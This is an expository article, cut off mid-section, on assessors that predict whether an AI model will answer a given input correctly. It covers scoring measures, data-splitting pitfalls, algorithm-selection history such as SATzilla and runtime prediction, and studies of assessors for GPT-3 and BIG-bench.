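# Predicting whether an AI model will succeed on a given input

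## What is predicted, from what information, and when

An assessor is a program that estimates, before an AI model answers a question, how likely the answer is to be right. The usual measure of a model's quality is its average score on a test, which is of limited use to somebody with a single question. Suppose a nurse wants to check a drug dose with a language model that answers 70% of such questions correctly. She cannot tell from that figure whether the model will answer her question correctly, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones.

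A person's intuition about which inputs a model will fail on is a weak guide. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessors, cites a 2024 forecasting challenge in which people barely beat chance at guessing which questions OpenAI's GPT-4 would get right.

How much an assessor could help the nurse depends on how the failures are distributed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a research programme on the subject, illustrates this with six self-driving systems that have the same expected performance of 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on the fog, so a passenger who looks at the map or out of the window has a fair idea of when to worry. Predicting the failures of two more systems requires both facts. For the remaining two, neither road nor fog gives a simple rule, so their passengers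 are in roughly the same position as the nurse.

### Instances, scores and records

An instance is one input on which a model is tested or used: a question, a prompt, or a task for an agent (a model that acts through software tools). The subject model is the model whose success the assessor predicts. In the simplest case, its score on an instance is 1 for success and 0 for failure, but the same scheme works for safety or any other measurable outcome. An evaluation record is one row of test data containing the model, the instance and the score. Many such records exist. The data set behind *EmbedLLM* (2024) has about four million records of whether a model answered correctly, covering 112 open models and 36,054 questions from ten public benchmarks.

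In symbols, an assessor is an estimate of

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{system}, \text{instance}),$$

a form that goes back to Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, who proposed training such estimators on test results. An assessor that serves only one model can leave the system out of the formula. It can never use the correct answer, as *100 instances is all you need* (2024) points out in a footnote: anyone who had the correct answer would have no need to ask the model.

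Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) therefore measure success on a question as the share of correct answers over repeated attempts, 50 for smaller models and five for a larger one. They also use three yes-or-no definitions: whether the model's single most probable answer is correct, whether the most frequent of several answers is correct, and whether at least one of several answers is correct. A model can succeed on a question under one of these definitions and fail under another.

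Limits on length also matter, because the subject model is a model together with its settings. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a single-author preprint, Kirin (2026) reran a set of school mathematics problems with two limits on the number of tokens (the word-pieces in which a model reads and writes). With 224 tokens, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With 448, 94.2% of the answers from which a program could extract a result were correct. An assessor trained on scores from the shorter limit would have learned, in large part, to predict which solutions run long.

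### Three moments at which to judge

The earliest time to predict success is before the subject model has seen the instance. The assessor then has the instance and any information already recorded about the model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) lists several ways to represent the instance for the assessor, including the raw text, averages of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), and ratings of the mental demands of the question. When the outcome is either right or wrong, the assessor can be any standard two-class classifier. The paper's assessors include random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and a fine-tuned language model with eight billion parameters. A large part of the appeal of predicting this early is that the subject model does not have to run.

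A prediction can also be made slightly later, after the subject model has read the instance but before it has written anything. By then the model has computed activations, which are long lists of numbers at each of its layers, and a small classifier called a probe can be trained on them. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on activations from this point to predict whether the answer would be correct. Other researchers have used such activations to predict the structure and content of the answer, or the risk that the model will make something up, according to the review of earlier work in *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026).

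One can also ask the model for its confidence at this stage. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten open models for their confidence before they answered, so that the estimate would reflect whether the model knows the answer. An estimate given after answering might instead reflect the model checking its own work.

The last stage at which a prediction can be made is after the model has finished its answer, when much new evidence is available. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the text of the answer, the probabilities of its tokens, the agreement among repeated answers and the activations behind them. In one task, the model had to name the catalogue identifier of a software weakness or an attack technique, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist.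 For one of the two models, a detector given only the identifiers ranked a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one 98% of the time, though it probably helped that the same identifiers could appear in both training and test data. A forecast made before the model answered could not have used the identifiers, because the model had not yet written them.

A predictor may use the input and the model's activations from processing it. Judging a finished answer is verification, a separate problem with its own methods, discussed below only for comparison. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same distinction between "anticipative" and "reactive" predictors and grants that deciding after seeing the output is easier. The benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues also lets assessors use activations on the input but not outputs. They exclude outputs to avoid running the model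 where it will predictably fail, and so that persuasive answers cannot sway the assessor.

*General Scales* uses "assessor" only for a model external to the subject, which would exclude a probe, while Pacchiardi and colleagues apply the word to both external models and probes. The wider sense is more convenient, since the two kinds of predictor give the same sort of estimate and are alternatives for the same uses.

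Predicting success is harder to distinguish from checking an answer when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Kirin first read the activations of such a model just before the line containing its final answer, and described the result as "strictly pre-answer". A later audit of 1,557 answers found that in 56% of them, the reasoning had already stated the correct conclusion. A probe's accuracy at that point cannot show whether it is predicting success or checking an answer already written. Kirin then used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded every case in which the model had already committed to an answer by then. This is still later than the point at which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read activations, and results from the two points are not interchangeable.

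### One outcome or an average

In a better-known kind of forecast, developers predict a planned model's average score on a whole benchmark from its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), for example, predicts results on whole tasks from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

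A forecast of a model's average score on a benchmark can be accurate without helping a nurse decide whether to trust a particular answer. If the model gets 70% of the questions right, a forecaster who gives 70% for every question will predict the average exactly but won't separate the good answers from the bad ones. It is easier to go from forecasts for single questions to a forecast for the benchmark, because they can be averaged and their errors partly cancel.

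### Scoring an assessor on four instances

Suppose the subject model answers four questions and gets three right. Its base rate, the average success rate, is 0.75, and the simplest possible assessor gives 0.75 for everything. Another assessor gives a different estimate for each question:

| Question | Outcome | Estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right (1) | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | right (1) | 0.8 | 0.04 |
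| 3 | right (1) | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 4 | wrong (0) | 0.7 | 0.49 |

The Brier score is the mean of the last column, here 0.175, and lower is better. The constant estimate of 0.75 scores 0.1875, so the second assessor does slightly better, despite its confidence about question 4.

Discrimination is how well the estimates rank successes above failures. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. The table has three such pairs. Questions 1 and 2 rank above question 4, the only failure, but question 3 ranks below it, so the AUROC is two thirds. The constant assessor gives every question the same estimate, so every pair is a tie. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.5, the value expected from random guessing.

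Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the instances to which an assessor gives 80%, the model should get about 80% right. Four questions are too few to check this, though the average estimate matches the base rate. Calibration and discrimination can vary independently. Halving every estimate in the table preserves their order, so the AUROC is still two thirds, but the Brier score rises to 0.32 because the assessor now predicts failure on nearly every question. The constant assessor, by contrast, is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one question from another.

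Lugoloobi and colleagues measured a case similar to the nurse's. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, solved 72.4% of the problems they gave it, counting one answer per problem. A linear probe on the model's activations before it wrote anything predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84, averaged over three sets of problems. A predictor that used only the question's length reached 0.61, and one that used its words reached 0.64. Success was clearly predictable, but mostly not from simple text features like these.

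How much an assessor can improve on the base rate depends on why the nurse's model is right 70% of the time. An assessor that always states a base rate of *q* has a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*), as Pacchiardi and colleagues note, which for the nurse's model is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the same score for the best possible predictor of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If the model always gets the same 70 questions in a hundred right, a perfect assessor would lower the score to 0. If it gets every question right seven times in ten, no assessor can get below 0.21. Running the model many times on each question, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did, can show where a real model lies between these extremes.

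### Keeping the records of one instance together

An assessor must be tested on records it was not trained on. When several records share an instance, a random split is a poor test because results on the same instance can end up in both the training and test sets. *EmbedLLM*, for example, uses results from 112 models. Putting a random 80% of its records into training would include about 90 of the 112 results on a typical question. An assessor could then predict the other 22 well by memorising that nearly every model fails that question, without learning anything about what makes a question hard. *EmbedLLM* therefore splits the records by question, so that all 112 results on a question are in the same set.

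*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) describes the same problem in training classifiers to judge whether a model's response is harmful. Sixteen models had responded to each question, and the solution was again to keep all rows with the same question text together, regardless of which model or attack technique produced them. Repeated answers from a single model also cause this problem. Kirin reports that an earlier paper and earlier versions of the preprint built several training rows from each source item and split the rows at random, which inflated the results.

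The reason for the rule is that a test should resemble use. The nurse's question is new, and no file exists of how a hundred other models did on it. (A laboratory that wants to know how a new model will do on an old benchmark does have such a file, and may fairly use it. That is a different forecast.)

Splitting by question is a minimum. Two questions about the same drug can overlap heavily even when their wording differs, and Yax and colleagues went further by assigning whole topics to either training or test, with about 90% of the questions in training. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* describes a different kind of leak. With a random split, the predictor could be tested on a model's result with two worked examples in the prompt after training on the same model's results, on the same task, with one and with three. Performance fell with each stricter split. An AUROC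 is therefore hard to interpret unless the splitting rule is reported with it.

### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about how best to estimate whether a model will succeed. Some train a separate predictor on test results. Others use the subject model's own words, token probabilities or activations. A third group measures the model's abilities and the instance's demands on common scales and compares them, an approach rooted in item response theory, a statistical framework for analyzing exams. Researchers also disagree about what a predictor's good score shows, since it may have learned only that some tasks are hard and some models are strong, and about whether a model has any information about its own success that an outsider lacks. Other open questions are how well predictions carry over to new models and benchmarks, how useful they are to someone who has to act on them, and whether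 developers should report predictability alongside accuracy or prioritize it over accuracy.

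## Earlier work on choosing algorithms and predicting their running time

Long before language models, computer scientists needed to predict how a program would perform on a single input because they often had several programs for the same job and had to pick one. In 1976 John Rice described this as the algorithm selection problem. His formulation includes a set of problems, a set of algorithms for solving them, a performance measure such as running time, and features of each problem that a program can compute. The task is to find a mapping from a problem's features to the algorithm that will perform best on it.

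COSEAL's *Algorithm Selection*, a reference page by a group of researchers in this field, gives a modern definition. Instances *i* come from a distribution *D*, and *m*(*i*, *a*) is the performance of algorithm *a* on instance *i*. The goal is the mapping *s* from instances to algorithms that optimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{i \sim D}\; m(i, s(i)).$$

In practice *s* takes an instance's features as input, so two instances with identical features always get the same algorithm, even if each is better suited to a different one. The choice of features therefore limits how good any selector can be.

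One way to build a selector is to predict the performance of every algorithm and run the one with the best predicted performance. The predictions need not be very accurate. If two algorithms are predicted to take one minute and two minutes, and they actually take ten and twenty, the selector still picks the faster one.

### How much there is to gain from choosing

Much of the work on algorithm selection concerns propositional satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT instance is a logical formula, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to verify hardware and software, and researchers enter their solvers in regular competitions.

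*SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) ran seven solvers on 4,811 formulas from past competitions. The table shows the share of formulas that four of these solvers each solved within 20 minutes, counting only formulas that at least one of the seven could solve.

| Solver | Random formulas | Handmade | Industrial | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March_dl04 | 85% | 80% | 42% | 73% |
| Minisat 2.0 | 62% | 73% | 76% | 69% |
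| Eureka | 40% | 59% | 84% | 57% |
| Kcnfs06 | 81% | 33% | 13% | 50% |

March_dl04 is the single best solver here, meaning the algorithm with the best average performance over the whole set. It fails on more than half of the solvable industrial formulas, most of which Eureka can solve.

The virtual best solver is an imaginary selector that picks the best algorithm for every instance and spends no time choosing. It would score 100% in the table by definition. In one track of the 2014 SAT Competition, the best of 35 solvers solved 77% of 300 formulas, and the virtual best solver would have solved 92%.

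These two yardsticks mark the range in which a selector can be useful, and researchers often report how much of the gap between them a selector closes. Researchers later used both to evaluate programs that choose among language models. The upper yardstick overstates what a selector can achieve when results depend partly on chance. If ten programs each have an independent 50% chance of solving a problem, at least one succeeds 99.9% of the time, but no selector could predict which one.

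### Predicting the running time of one solver

Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham (2002), in *Learning the Empirical Hardness of Optimization Problems*, wanted to know why a solver can take a fraction of a second on one instance and most of a day on another of the same size. They studied combinatorial auctions, in which people bid for bundles of goods and get either the whole bundle or nothing. The auctioneer has to solve the winner determination problem, which means finding the set of bids that brings in the most money without selling anything twice. They used CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, as the solver.

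They generated instances from nine artificial distributions with randomly chosen settings. Since more goods and bids were already known to make the problem harder, they held both numbers fixed in each data set. They also removed any bid if another bid offered at least as much money for the same goods or a subset of them. The main data set had 4,500 instances, each with 256 goods and 1,000 bids. Solution times ranged from 0.01 seconds to 22 hours, even though the experimenters stopped CPLEX when its search grew too large. Collecting the times for all three data sets took about three years of processor time.

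They computed 35 features for each instance, then discarded redundant ones, leaving 25. Many describe a graph of conflicts, in which each bid is a point and a line joins any two bids that include the same good. Some describe the spread of prices. A few measure how far the solution is from whole numbers in an easier version of the problem, where the auctioneer may accept fractions of bids.

They then fitted a regression to the logarithm of the running time. If they had used raw seconds, a slight error on an instance that takes nine hours would have outweighed a tenfold error on a very quick one.

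The regression was trained on 80% of the instances and tested on the rest. A simple linear model had a mean absolute error of 0.399 on the main data set, or a factor of about 2.5. Its predictions were correct to within a factor of ten on 93% of the test instances. Adding the products of all pairs of features reduced the error to 0.183, or a factor of about 1.5.

Some of this accuracy may have come from recognising which distribution an instance belonged to. Some distributions were always easy for CPLEX and others were nearly always hard, so the overall error does not show how accurate the predictions were within a single distribution. But running times within most distributions varied by several orders of magnitude, so knowing the distribution alone would have left much of the variation unexplained.

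Leyton-Brown and colleagues also wanted the model to explain what makes an instance hard. Its coefficients can mislead, because two strongly correlated features can both have large coefficients even if neither matters. They instead looked for a small set of features that predicted nearly as well as the full set, and measured how much worse the predictions became without each one. For the linear model, seven features were enough. Predictions worsened most without the density of the conflict graph, which is the fraction of possible conflicts between bids that actually exist. None of the seven features concerned prices, which is surprising for an auction. This may be partly because removing dominated bids had already taken out those with the most unusual prices.

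Researchers came to call this kind of predictor an empirical hardness model. It is much like an assessor, but it predicts running time instead of success.

### SATzilla

SATzilla combines one such model per solver into a selector. Xu and colleagues describe what the 2007 version does with a new formula:

1. It runs one or two fast solvers for a few seconds, in case the formula is easy. On the mixed set of formulas, five seconds of March_dl04 were enough for 43.4% of them.
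2. It computes 48 features, such as the ratio of clauses to variables. If this takes more than 60 seconds, it gives up and runs a backup solver.
3. It predicts the running time of every solver in its portfolio from the features.
4. It runs the solver with the lowest prediction. If that solver crashes, it runs the next one.

A few of the features come from trial runs of about a second, a compromise between judging from the input alone and running a solver to the end.

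When collecting training data, the experimenters stopped any run that reached 20 minutes. Many runs did, and for these they knew only that the true time was longer. Discarding the stopped runs would remove the hardest cases from the data, and recording them as 20 minutes would make hard formulas look easier than they are. SATzilla instead uses a technique from survival analysis, the branch of statistics used to estimate, for example, how long people now alive will live. It first fits a model as if the stopped runs had finished at 20 minutes. It then uses this model to estimate how long each stopped run would have taken, given that it took more than 20 minutes, and fits a new model with those estimates. It repeats these last two steps until the estimates settle.

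SATzilla's predictions also improved when it had separate models for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Since a new formula's type is unknown, a classifier estimates it from the same features, and SATzilla weights the two models accordingly. The classifier was right on 94% of the random formulas and 70% of the handmade ones, so for random formulas, features that are quick to compute were usually enough to predict satisfiability, which is what the solver is run to determine.

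An early version of SATzilla came second in two categories of the SAT competition and third in another. In 2007, SATzilla competed against more than 30 solvers and won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze. These results are better evidence than a test by its own developers would be, because the organisers chose the formulas and other teams entered the competing solvers.

In later tests on the mixed set, an improved version solved 92.9% of the formulas that at least one solver could solve, compared with 62.9% for the best single solver. This closed about four fifths of the gap to the virtual best solver. On industrial formulas, the improved version solved 93.1% and the best single solver 85.9%, which closed about half of a much smaller gap.

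The improved version could also predict each solver's competition score instead of its running time. A failed run scores zero, so it was no longer necessary to guess how long the run would have taken. Predicting scores is closer to what an assessor does, and it had a precedent in AI planning, the study of programs that work out sequences of actions. Howe and co-workers had predicted both a planner's running time and its probability of success, and had ordered the available planners by probability of success divided by running time.

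A selector can choose a solver without predicting running times. In *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, Nikolić (2011) considered SATzilla hard to understand and modify, and proposed a nearest-neighbour method as a simpler and more efficient alternative. Such a method finds the training formulas most similar to the new one and chooses a solver based on how the solvers performed on them.

### Which regression method predicts best

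SATzilla's original models used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012), Hutter, Xu and colleagues compared two versions of ridge regression with a small neural network, an approximate Gaussian process, a single regression tree and a random forest. They tested the models on 11 algorithms and 35 combinations of algorithm and instance set, drawn from SAT, the travelling salesperson problem and mixed integer programming (optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers).

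Random forests were best overall, and on SAT they always had the lowest error. Minisat's running times on a mixture of competition formulas varied by almost six orders of magnitude. The forest's typical error on them was a factor of about three, compared with about ten for the ridge regression closest to SATzilla's. Hutter and colleagues attribute this advantage to how trees divide the data. Each part gets its own predictions, and unusual instances in one part do not distort the predictions in another. On the most varied set of mixed integer problems, ridge regression made a few predictions so extreme that its average error became meaningless. On uniform sets of travelling salesperson problems, ridge regression and the Gaussian process were slightly better than the forest.

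Even with the less accurate ridge models, SATzilla won five medals in each of the 2007 and 2009 competitions. When one solver would finish in a second and another would run out of time, a tenfold error in predicted running time seldom changes which solver is chosen.

The features mattered more than the method. For Minisat on a set of hardware verification formulas, a forest given only the numbers of variables and clauses had an error of 1.1 on the logarithmic scale, or more than a factor of ten. Features that took 11 seconds on average to compute reduced the error to 0.25. The full set took 136 seconds and reduced it only slightly further, to 0.19. The test instances in all these comparisons came from the same collections as the training instances, so the errors would probably be larger on a new kind of formula.

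### Difficulty in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers took up Rice's problem in the early 1990s, according to *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection* (2009). In their version, called meta-learning, they mostly tried to predict which learning algorithm would do best on a classification problem. Each instance, in Rice's sense, was a whole data set, and they predicted an algorithm's average accuracy on it.

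Other work chose a classifier for each example. In 2004 Ferri, Flach and Hernández-Orallo proposed delegating classifiers, which build on Chow's earlier rule for letting a classifier decline uncertain cases. The first classifier handles the examples on which its confidence is high and passes the rest to a second, which is trained only on such leftovers and can delegate to a third in the same way. Each classifier delegates based on its own confidence, without an outside predictor. In SATzilla, by contrast, the solvers report no confidence and separate models make all the forecasts.

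Instance hardness is how likely learning algorithms are to misclassify a particular example. Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier (2014) related it to where the example lies among the others, for instance in a region where two classes overlap. Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues objected in *When AI Difficulty is Easy* (2022) that many such measures need the surrounding data and so cannot explain from the example alone why it is hard.

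Their alternative begins with a table of which systems got which instances right. They had such tables for 18 benchmarks, with 10 to 2,310 systems each. The simplest measure of an instance's difficulty is the share of systems that fail on it. They preferred an estimate from item response theory, which gives less weight to erratic systems that fail on easy instances and succeed on hard ones. They then trained a regression model to predict this difficulty from an instance's features, so that they could estimate the difficulty of a new instance without running all the systems on it.

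On data sets with ready-made features, random forests again did best. The rank correlation between their predictions and the estimated difficulty was 0.90 for recognising printed letters and 0.73 for diagnosing diabetes. Results were also good for most image sets. They were poor for both text benchmarks, where the task was to classify a passage as positive or negative, even with the language model BERT as the predictor. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that each text benchmark had fewer than 900 instances to learn from, so the poor results may be due more to the amount of data than to the use of text.

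When each instance has a single difficulty value, as in the simplest form of item response theory, the system with the highest ability has the best predicted chance on every instance. A selector that relied on these predictions would always choose the same system. The SAT solvers don't fit this pattern, because March_dl04 is far ahead of Eureka on random formulas and far behind on industrial ones. A shared difficulty scale is more useful for deciding whether to trust a system that somebody has already chosen.

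### What changed with language models

A program can quickly check a SAT solver's satisfying assignment by putting the values into the formula. Solvers usually fail by running out of time, which is obvious to the user, so a bad choice by SATzilla wastes time but the user can try another solver. A language model returns an answer whether it is right or wrong, and a nurse asking about a drug dose would have to look up the correct figure to find out which. Some outputs are easier to check, such as code that comes with tests, but in general the forecast has to be about correctness, and the user may never learn whether it was accurate. Correctness is also less informative to train on than running time, which shows how hard an instance was, because a right-or-wrong label does not distinguish a narrow success from an easy one.

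Free text also makes it harder to construct features. Leyton-Brown and colleagues wrote that no automatic way of constructing features existed, and that researchers had to rely on their knowledge of the problem. This was feasible for auctions and logical formulas because they have a fixed structure. For example, researchers can compute a formula's ratio of clauses to variables. Free-text questions lack that structure, so predictors for language models use embeddings, activations or demand ratings instead.

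Language models also go out of date faster than data about them can be collected and used. Records of a solver's running times stay valid for as long as people use the same program. SATzilla's developers still had March_dl04, a solver from 2004, in their portfolio after the 2007 competition. Developers of language models often replace them within months, and the new version may fail on different questions. An assessor trained on the old version's results then needs new test results, unless the two versions are similar enough for its predictions to carry over.

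## The case for a separate predictor trained on test results

After testing a model, developers usually publish its average score and make little further use of the individual results. In the 2022 paper that introduced assessors, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argued that this wastes information. They blamed many of the problems with AI on poor assessment of how systems behave, rather than on the systems' limitations. An average lacks detail and doesn't measure the uncertainty in how a system will behave on a new problem. They proposed training a predictor on the individual test results and providing one with every deployed AI system.

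Suppose the nurse's model was tested on drug questions, two thirds about adults and one third about children. It got 90% of the questions about adults right and 30% of the questions about children, or 70% overall. A nurse on a children's ward who relies on the average will trust the model far too much. An assessor trained on the individual results could predict about a 30% chance of a correct answer to a typical question from her ward. The hospital could also estimate the model's accuracy on each ward by averaging the assessor's predictions over the questions staff ask there. In this simple case, a table with two rows would work as well. A trained predictor is more useful when many differences between questions matter at once, or when nobody knows in advance which differences matter.

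In *Training on the Test Set*, only the assessor learns from the test results. The subject model stays unchanged, so despite the paper's title, this doesn't break the rule that developers should never train a model on the questions they will use to test it. The results should come from questions that were not in the subject model's training data. The model may have memorised the answers to its training questions, and an assessor that learned from those would overestimate how often the model will succeed on new ones.

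*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) gives further reasons to prefer an external predictor. An outside auditor can build one without help from the subject model's developer. It can learn from the results of many systems, whereas a model's own confidence reflects only that model. It can also predict any outcome that testers can measure. For example, a predictor whose training data include toxicity scores can estimate whether a language model's answer will be toxic. The model's token probabilities don't estimate this, even if they are well calibrated.

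The main drawback is the need for scored results, and for new ones when the model changes.

### The estimator and its inputs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write an assessor as

$$\hat{R}(r \mid \pi, \mu),$$

the estimated probability of a result *r*, given a system with profile π and a problem μ. For right-or-wrong answers, this is the probability of success from the first section. The profile can cover a system's architecture, its settings and the conditions of its deployment.

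The assessor trains on evaluation records, with features of the system and the instance as inputs and the score as the label.

An assessor can serve one model or many. *100 instances is all you need* calls the two kinds specific and generic. Let *f*(*p*) be a list of numbers that describes a prompt *p*, and let *z* be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Training a specific assessor means finding the classifier *h* that minimises

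$$\sum_i \ell\big(h(f(p_i)),\, z_i\big),$$

where ℓ is a penalty for predictions that are far from the outcome. A generic assessor also needs a description *g*(*m*) of each model, and its training sums over models as well as prompts:

$$\sum_j \sum_i \ell\big(h(g(m_j), f(p_i)),\, z_{j,i}\big).$$

A specific assessor needs a large set of results from the model it predicts. A generic assessor can use results from older models, but it needs a description that makes a new model comparable with them. The number of parameters is hard to use for this because developers of proprietary models often keep it secret, and details of architecture and training data differ too much between models to fit a standard list. *100 instances* instead describes each model by its results on a small set of reference questions, which is mainly useful for new models. On questions like those in the training data, specific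 assessors always did better than generic ones, though usually by a small margin.

If a generic assessor's *h* only adds a contribution from the model to one from the prompt, it ranks all prompts in the same order for every model, so it cannot represent reversals like those among the SAT solvers. Decision trees can represent them because they can split on a prompt feature differently for different models. A logistic regression can do so only if the designer adds products of model features and prompt features as inputs.

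### Predicting which data-wrangling problems GPT-3 would fail

In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) built what they believed was the first assessor for language models. The language model's task was data wrangling, which means converting data into a standard format. For example, a user might have a spreadsheet with dates and times in a dozen styles and time zones, and want them all in one. The user converts a row or two by hand, and the language model has to infer the pattern and convert the rest.

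Zhou and colleagues used existing results from two families of models on 119 tasks in seven domains: dates, emails, free text, names, phone numbers, times and units. Of these results, 146,000 came from four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters and were given zero to ten worked examples per prompt. Another 86,000 came from 22 of Google's BIG-G models, which had 2 million to 128 billion parameters and were given at most three examples per prompt. An output counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly.

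The instance features were simple yes-or-no facts about the prompt's text. For each piece of text, a program recorded 54 of them, such as whether the text contains digits, begins with a lower-case letter or includes an @ sign. A prompt with two worked examples has five pieces (two inputs, two outputs and the new input), which makes 270 features. The system features included the model's identity, number of parameters and family.

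The assessor was a random forest of 100 decision trees, trained on 194,000 records and tested on 38,000. Zhou and colleagues kept all records of an instance together when they split the data.

For GPT-3, the forest was compared with the probability the model assigned to its own answer. This comparison favours GPT-3, because that probability exists only once the model has answered.

| Model | AUROC, assessor | AUROC, GPT-3's confidence | Brier score, assessor | Brier score, GPT-3's confidence |
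|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (350 million) | 0.901 | 0.908 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| Babbage (1.3 billion) | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.141 | 0.116 |
| Curie (6.7 billion) | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.130 | 0.108 |
| Davinci (175 billion) | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.125 | 0.096 |
| All four together | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.135 | 0.110 |

Predicting the base rate for every instance would have given a Brier score between 0.24 and 0.25, and both predictors did far better. The forest predicted success almost as well as GPT-3's own confidence did, without any access to the model. But its disadvantage grew with model size, from 0.007 AUROC for Ada to 0.027 for Davinci, the model a user would most want to avoid running on inputs where it will fail.

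Zhou and colleagues split each Brier score into calibration loss, which comes from stated probabilities that differ from the observed frequencies, and refinement loss, which would remain after correcting those probabilities. Over all four models, the forest was worse by 0.019 on calibration and by only 0.006 on refinement. Most of the difference may therefore be easy to remove, for instance with isotonic regression, which adjusts the probabilities to match observed frequencies while keeping the instances in order. For Davinci, the refinement gap was 0.012, twice as large, and this kind of correction would not close it.

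#### Where the forest's accuracy came from

Zhou and colleagues retrained the forest with different sets of features. The AUROC was between 0.909 and 0.917 when the features included the model's identity or its number of parameters, and between 0.865 and 0.869 when they included neither. Leaving out both also raised the Brier score from about 0.13 to about 0.17. Larger models succeed more often, so either feature helps to separate records of strong models from records of weak ones. The model's family made little difference, possibly because the models mostly solved the same instances.

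The text features were thus enough for most of the forest's discrimination, but they reflect more than the difficulty of the problem. A prompt with more worked examples has more features present, so the features also indicate how many examples it contains. Earlier tests had found that Davinci got 56% of such problems right with one example, 68% with four and almost 90% with ten, so a predictor that only counted examples would have separated many successes from failures. The training and test data also could share tasks, though not instances, so the forest could have learned during training that a certain kind of date conversion usually fails.

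The BIG-G results show how pooling results from several models can raise the AUROC. It was 0.884 for all the dense BIG-G models pooled. It was lower for each model separately, falling as low as 0.741, except for the smallest model, which was right about 1% of the time. A pooled AUROC includes comparisons between a strong model's success and a weak model's failure, which a predictor can often get right from the models' sizes alone. This matters less for GPT-3, because the AUROC for each of its four versions was close to the pooled figure.

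Very weak models also make the Brier score look better than it should, because they are nearly always wrong and there is little left to predict. The smallest of the sparse BIG-G models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, was right 1.8% of the time, so stating 1.8% every time would have scored about 0.018. The forest's Brier score was 0.005 on this model, compared with 0.125 for Davinci.

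#### What rejection would have saved

To show what the forest could be used for, Zhou and colleagues had it reject every GPT-3 instance for which it put the probability of success below 1%. They then compared its decisions with what the models had actually done:

| | Model failed | Model succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 5,114 | 226 | 5,340 |
| Accepted | 6,004 | 13,481 | 19,485 |
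| Total | 11,118 | 13,707 | 24,825 |

(The paper's text gives a total of 24,604, which does not match its four counts. The shares below use the counts.)

The forest rejected 21.5% of the instances, including 46% of all failures and only 1.6% of all successes. Accuracy was 55.2% on the full set and 69.2% on the accepted instances. This filtering may help somebody who pays for each run, but almost a third of the accepted instances still failed, so a user could not rely on an answer just because the forest had accepted the question.

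The forest was also poorly calibrated on the instances it rejected. Its estimates implied that fewer than 1% of them would succeed, but 4.2% did. This affects who should use the rule, because rejecting an instance is worthwhile when the expected value of an answer is less than the cost of running the model. At a success rate below 1%, rejection would save more than 100 runs for each correct answer lost, but it actually saved about 24. A user who values a correct answer at 50 runs would therefore be worse off rejecting these instances.

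Zhou and colleagues treated the share of instances rejected as roughly the share of computing saved. The true saving was probably smaller. The smaller models failed more often, so they probably accounted for a disproportionate share of the rejected instances, and they take far less computing to run. Davinci has 500 times as many parameters as Ada. Prompts with no worked examples also fail more often, and they take the least computing because they are the shortest. The forest itself adds very little computing, since one prediction takes about 1,400 comparisons.

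These results are old and come from converting dates and phone numbers, a narrow task with very regular inputs. *100 instances* notes that OpenAI discontinued its older models in January 2024. Zhou and colleagues asked whether assessors would work on other tasks, and Pacchiardi and colleagues later obtained weaker results in their benchmark for assessors.

### From one kind of task to more than a hundred

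In *Analysing the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo trained assessors on results from more than 100 tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of language model tests that also contains the data-wrangling problems. According to the summary by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, the assessors gave better confidence estimates than the subject models did, and the method worked across model sizes.

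This result is stronger for external predictors than the one in the data-wrangling study, where the assessor did slightly worse than the models' own confidence, and it covers much more varied material. The variety may have helped. Some BIG-bench tasks are much harder than others, so a predictor can partly predict success by recognizing which task a question belongs to. The summary, which was written by two of the study's three authors, does not break the result down by task.

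### Which measure of error to train on

When an answer is either right or wrong, there is only one score to predict. But many outcomes are a matter of degree, and testers can express the same result in several ways. Suppose a program forecasts how much energy each household will use, and a company wants to send advice only to households for which the forecast's squared error will be small. The obvious approach is to train an assessor on squared errors, but the company could also train it on another measure of error and convert its predictions to squared errors.

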